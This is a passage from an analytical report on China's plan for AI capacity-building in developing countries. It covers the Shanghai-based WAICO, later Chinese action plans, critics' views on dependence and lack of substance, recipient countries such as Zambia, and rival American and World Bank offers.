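This test may be too strict, because governments often announce a broad policy and then carry it out through agreements that never mention it. But without a rule like it, China could credit the same project to several documents. This has already happened with the October 2025 Workshop, which the foreign ministry counts under the Plan and the UN resolution, and which Yao lists among the achievements since the July 2025 action plan.

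### The new organization in Shanghai

The largest institution that China attributes to the Plan is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in September 2026 that China had established WAICO as part of implementing the Plan.

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Zambia, but no major Western economy. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

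By November China's legislature had ratified the agreement, and the foreign ministry was citing 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post based on a ministry briefing. That figure evidently includes countries that joined after the ceremony. Guo said at the briefing that China would work to get the organization physically up and running, which suggests it had not yet begun normal operations.

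WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists capacity-building as the first of its three priorities, to be pursued through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and the third is to support the UN's work on AI. If it works as intended, WAICO could give applicants a known place to take a request, which the Plan lacks.

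It is debatable whether WAICO counts as delivery on the Plan. WAICO could be the "international cooperation platform for AI capacity-building" offered in the Plan, but the Plan did not mention a new intergovernmental organization with members and a council. Premier Li Qiang first proposed WAICO in July 2025, on the day China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and SESEC traces WAICO's principles to Xi's 2023 Initiative. WAICO is better described as a later project that could help carry out the Plan. So far China has delivered the legal agreement and the members, but it has not yet delivered the training and technology.

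### What later documents add

China has issued several more documents on international AI cooperation since the Plan, including initiatives on open-source AI and on making AI agents work together. Four others extend parts of the Plan.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI governance for all countries. It goes further than the 2024 Plan on infrastructure, proposing common standards for computing power and for AI's energy and water use, according to *China announces action plan for global AI governance* (2025), a summary by the American standards body ANSI. In September 2025 China followed it with the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which makes the AI Plus goal a separate diplomatic programme.

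Two more action plans came out on 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's speech. China's planning commission and other departments issued one on AI cooperation and development. According to Science and Technology Daily, it offers affordable computing services to developing countries and the sharing of large models, algorithms and tools. It also covers cross-border data flows, which the 2024 Plan's actions leave out, and calls for "trusted data spaces" in selected fields. These are controlled systems in which organizations in different countries can share data.

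The other plan concerns AI ethics, and China's industry ministry helped guide it. The ministry will encourage developers to share tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy and reduce bias, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The 2024 Plan's actions don't cover privacy either.

These documents widen the range of help on offer, but most of it is no easier to check. The affordable computing services, for example, could matter to a university that can't buy its own processors, but the published summary gives no price, quantity or starting date. Xi's promises on training places and Mazu are still the easiest to check. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, and outsiders can count the centres as they open.

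## How outsiders judge the plan

Few outside analysts have written about the Plan itself. Most write about China's AI diplomacy as a whole, or about the networks and software that Chinese companies sell abroad, so their criticisms only partly apply to the Plan. The main exception is an article that Alex Colville wrote in the months after the launch for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese state media.

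### What China wants

Colville sees the Plan as a way to present China as an alternative to the United States, the leader in AI. Colville reads Wang's warning about hegemony as a criticism of American export controls, and notes that the official People's Daily praised the Plan for showing China's responsibility "as a major AI power". Colville also sees the choice of Zambia as symbolic, because the country received thousands of Chinese workers and large loans in the 1960s for one of China's earliest infrastructure projects abroad. That history could have mattered alongside the more practical reason, Zambia's role in the UN's digital negotiations.

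Colville goes further and argues, on weaker evidence, that the more influence China has over AI in other countries, the more it can dictate how the technology develops there. Colville quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, who said that makers of models that are good and cheap enough could set the minimum standard for safety and control. But Lee is a businessman describing a market opportunity, not an official explaining policy. The deals Colville cites, including Huawei's Arabic language model in Egypt, also predate the Plan.

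*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covers China's AI diplomacy in general. It discusses the workshops and the Group of Friends but never names the Plan. Basu argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting infrastructure and now also wants to shape the rules for AI. In Basu's view, working through the UN makes China's preference for state control look legitimate, while informal groups let it gather support before governments negotiate. Basu expects WAICO to serve the same purpose, with members agreeing on positions there before taking them to the UN.

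In one of the main examples, Basu makes the common mistake of crediting resolution 78/311 to the Group of Friends instead of the earlier core group, but the general point about coalitions still holds.

Part of the essay is also out of date. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but two months later many of them signed WAICO's founding agreement. But joining WAICO does not mean accepting China's views on state control, and Basu is probably right that many of these governments also want human rights safeguards.

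China describes its aims differently. The Permanent Missions of China and Zambia to the UN wrote in *From Divide to Synergy* (2025) that AI could be a global public good and that countries should cooperate to help the Global South. In July 2026, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington told the American news site Semafor that Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or imposing technological barriers".

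Both accounts can be true, since a government can gain influence by helping other countries. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, cites research by Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner, who found that countries receiving more of China's commercially oriented official finance vote more like China in the General Assembly. This is only a correlation, and the finance was for projects such as dams and ports. A week's course for two officials per country would presumably have much less effect.

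### Whether the help creates dependence

Thibaut wrote the study for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank. It examines the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, using Chinese policy documents, academic research and databases of development finance. It has no methods section, so readers can't easily tell how typical its examples are. Thibaut mentions the Plan only in passing and wrongly dates it to May 2025, eight months after its release.

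The main finding is that separate purchases can add up to lock-in, meaning that a country finds it too costly to change supplier. For example, a government that buys a mobile network from a Chinese company may then choose the same company's cloud service because the two work well together. Programmers write the ministries' software for that cloud, and technicians learn the company's standards. By then, replacing any one part means changing several others.

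Thibaut reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. These low prices, along with cheap state credit, help Chinese companies win contracts. But about 85 per cent of China's overseas development finance is debt, which recipients must repay whether or not a project works.

Thibaut's most useful example for judging the Plan is Tanzania. A Chinese-financed national broadband network gave more people internet access, but local firms got mostly low-value work and too few Tanzanians learned to run the system. Capacity-building is supposed to solve this problem, which is a reason to ask who will operate any project under the Plan after the Chinese engineers leave.

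A US State Department spokesperson made a similar charge more bluntly, telling Semafor that China's AI diplomacy begins with promises of partnership and ends in dependency on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard" technical standards. The department represents China's main competitor, so its view needs independent support. Tanzania provides some evidence against the idea that one purchase commits a country to the next. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's information technology commission, told Semafor that he was developing a national AI system on which local start-ups could use either Chinese or American models.

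Zambia's experience also suggests that dependence is not inevitable. For *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (2026), Hangwei Li interviewed officials and technology workers on visits to Lusaka between 2017 and 2023. The projects Li studied predate the Plan. Chinese lenders had committed about $962 million to ten digital projects in Zambia by 2024. Li concludes that the country depends heavily on Chinese technology, experts and standards.

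The largest of the projects Li describes, Smart Zambia, went to Huawei under President Edgar Lungu. Zambia's procurement authority approved the contract only after the government had signed it. Some officials thought the price was inflated, pointing to an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $200 each. They did not object formally because the president wanted the project.

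After Zambia defaulted on its debts in 2020 and changed government in 2021, officials were better able to push back. The new government cancelled the unspent part of Smart Zambia's second phase in 2022, and in 2023 a delegation went to Beijing to seek debt relief and better terms on a digital television project. Li warns that these gains were limited and sometimes fragile, partly because of staff reshuffles.

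A government's own skills and politics partly determine how dependent it becomes on Chinese suppliers. A course that taught officials to price a contract, or to write an exit clause into one, would make their governments less dependent. The published programmes of China's courses don't include such a session.

### The Fudan case for open models

Yao and his colleagues at Fudan University argue that Chinese help can increase recipient countries' autonomy, because open models and training can turn AI from a resource controlled by a few countries and companies into a tool that others can adapt. A government can run an open model on its own servers, where the developer can't switch it off. In June 2026, by contrast, US export controls on two of Anthropic's models seriously disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them, according to Semafor.

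Malaysia is one of Yao's examples of "sovereign" AI. A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from China's DeepSeek. A national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Yao presents this as autonomy because Malaysians operate the system and control their data. By Thibaut's argument, it would be closer to dependence, because Chinese companies supply both the chips and the models.

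The disagreement is about how easily Malaysia could replace each part. The models are easier to replace than the chips, because anyone with a copy of a model can move it to other hardware with some work. But Malaysia would get future versions only if the developers kept publishing them. Open models therefore reduce only part of Malaysia's dependence.

They don't settle the question of political bias either. Basu warns that Chinese models might censor subjects such as the right to protest in any country where they are used. Semafor cites the analyst Samm Sacks, who argues that the censorship is not uniform and that some models answer questions abroad that they would block in China. Sacks also argues that users can change the restrictions in open models. This is a good point, but it helps only governments whose staff can find and remove the bias.

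Yao's team also writes that AI cooperation should not stop at "equipment procurement, platform access, or short-term training", the kind of help China most often provides. They want long-term work on local computing, data governance, specialist training, models for languages with little online text, and tools for testing safety. They warn that without it, countries in the Global South may remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products.

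These sympathetic Chinese researchers were writing about cooperation between richer and poorer countries in general, not criticizing the Plan. But their warning applies to it, because the Plan's only promise with a number attached is for workshops and seminars. By their standard, China could keep that promise in full without providing effective capacity-building.

### Whether there is enough substance

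Jun Wu, another Fudan academic, wrote *From innovation to deployment*, the Internet Policy Review opinion piece that criticized the July 2025 plan for lacking operational substance. The piece broadly favours China's approach, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as rivalry.

Wu's two main examples apply to the 2024 Plan to different degrees. The first is that China's commitments on technology transfer and two-way data governance still lack a mechanism for carrying them out. This fits the Plan well, since the Plan offers cooperation on models and data but doesn't explain how a country would obtain either.

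Wu's other example is that China promises greener computing without transparent carbon accounting or independent checks. This barely applies to the 2024 Plan, in which China offers to use AI against climate change but promises nothing about the energy AI consumes. Wu's general point about verification does apply, because China alone decides what to report about the Plan.

Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, reached a similar conclusion about China's AI diplomacy as a whole. Semafor quotes him as writing that the moves are symbolically significant but "don't have much substance".

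The criticism that the Plan delivers little is compatible with the fear of dependence if the two concern different things. Huawei's networks and cloud services could create dependence, but they spread through commercial contracts that mostly have nothing to do with the Plan. The Plan itself has so far delivered too little to have that effect. It could still make dependence more likely if officials meet Chinese suppliers on one of its courses and later buy from them, but none of these critics gives an example of that happening.

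### What recipients say

Zambian officials want Chinese help and openly acknowledge its risks. Chola Milambo, Zambia's UN ambassador, told a meeting in May 2026 that developing countries should stop asking whether to engage with AI and ask how to do so on fair terms, guided by their own priorities. The Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN reported his remarks in *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026).

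That August, Zambia and China opened talks on closer AI cooperation, covering infrastructure, skills and applications suited to local needs. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that senior Zambian officials attached conditions about sovereignty.

Zambia's separate agreement to use Huawei's cloud and AI systems across all 25 ministries gives a better idea of what the country means by sovereignty. At the signing, the government's chief technology officer, Kasali Musenge, said every AI system in government must fit the national digital architecture, protect Zambia's control of its data and be secure by design. He also called dependence on outside expertise "a form of digital sovereignty risk", according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov’t* (2026).

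Under the agreement, Huawei is to train 5,000 Zambian technology professionals by 2028, which equals the total Xi promised to all developing countries over five years. These professionals could reduce Zambia's need for foreign experts, but because they would learn at Huawei's own academy, they might be best prepared to run Huawei's systems. For Zambia, Huawei's commercial training may matter much more than the government courses under the Plan.

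Most of the praise from recipients comes through Chinese channels. Ahmed Saleh, the Egyptian official impressed by the number of workshops, was speaking to the Shanghai government, which had hosted him. Brilliant Habeenzu, the senior civil servant at Zambia's technology ministry, was attending a conference in China in November 2026 when he told CRI Online that China's cooperation gave countries important opportunities to share in the benefits of AI (*中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享*, 2026). He also warned that uneven progress could widen the gaps between countries.

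In Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026), the president of an association of Zambians who had studied in China welcomed Africa's first AI-focused Confucius Institute, at Mulungushi University. He expected it to build local skills, but it had opened only two days earlier.

The three interviewees may well be sincere, but Chinese outlets choose whom to interview, and guests and graduates of Chinese programmes are more likely than most to be satisfied. None of them described anything that a ministry in their home country now does better because of the Plan.

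A government's purchases may reveal more about its views than its officials' speeches. Cameroon's government evidently sees no need to choose between Chinese and Western partners. One of its ministers, Minette Libom Li Likeng, praised China's open approach to cooperation in remarks published by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, and asked that no country be left on the margins of AI governance. But the director of Cameroon's information technology agency told Semafor that the country was testing a small AI model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe rather than a Chinese system.

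### What else is on offer

The Plan had an American rival from the start. Two days before Wang's speech, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight American technology companies. Basu reports that the Trump administration has since cut money and staff for cyber diplomacy at the State Department and withdrawn from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. The AI partnership may have closed, but this is a guess, because Basu doesn't mention it.

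The current American offer is mainly commercial. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. This offer weakens the American complaint about dependence on China, because a country that buys every layer from American companies would also find it expensive to switch suppliers. The United States prefers to share its technology with trusted partners, while China's Plan is open to any interested developing country.

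China has a much longer record of funding the infrastructure that AI depends on. Thibaut cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that China provided $679 billion for infrastructure in five sectors from 2013 to 2021, compared with $76 billion from the United States. Little of that money was for AI, and none of it came under the Plan, but it helps explain why governments take Chinese offers seriously even when they come without a budget, as the Plan does.

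Building AI capacity is expensive even for a large middle-income country. Yao reports that Brazil plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years. Most countries in the Global South need less than Brazil but have far less to spend, and a few workshops won't make up the shortfall.

Multilateral lenders offer more specific help. The World Bank is lending Zambia $100 million for its digital programme, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. The programme aims to lay 2,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, connect 500 government institutions and issue four million digital identity documents by 2031. Zambia must repay the loan, and the programme mostly covers basic digital infrastructure rather than AI. But it has a budget, targets and a deadline, which most of the Plan lacks.
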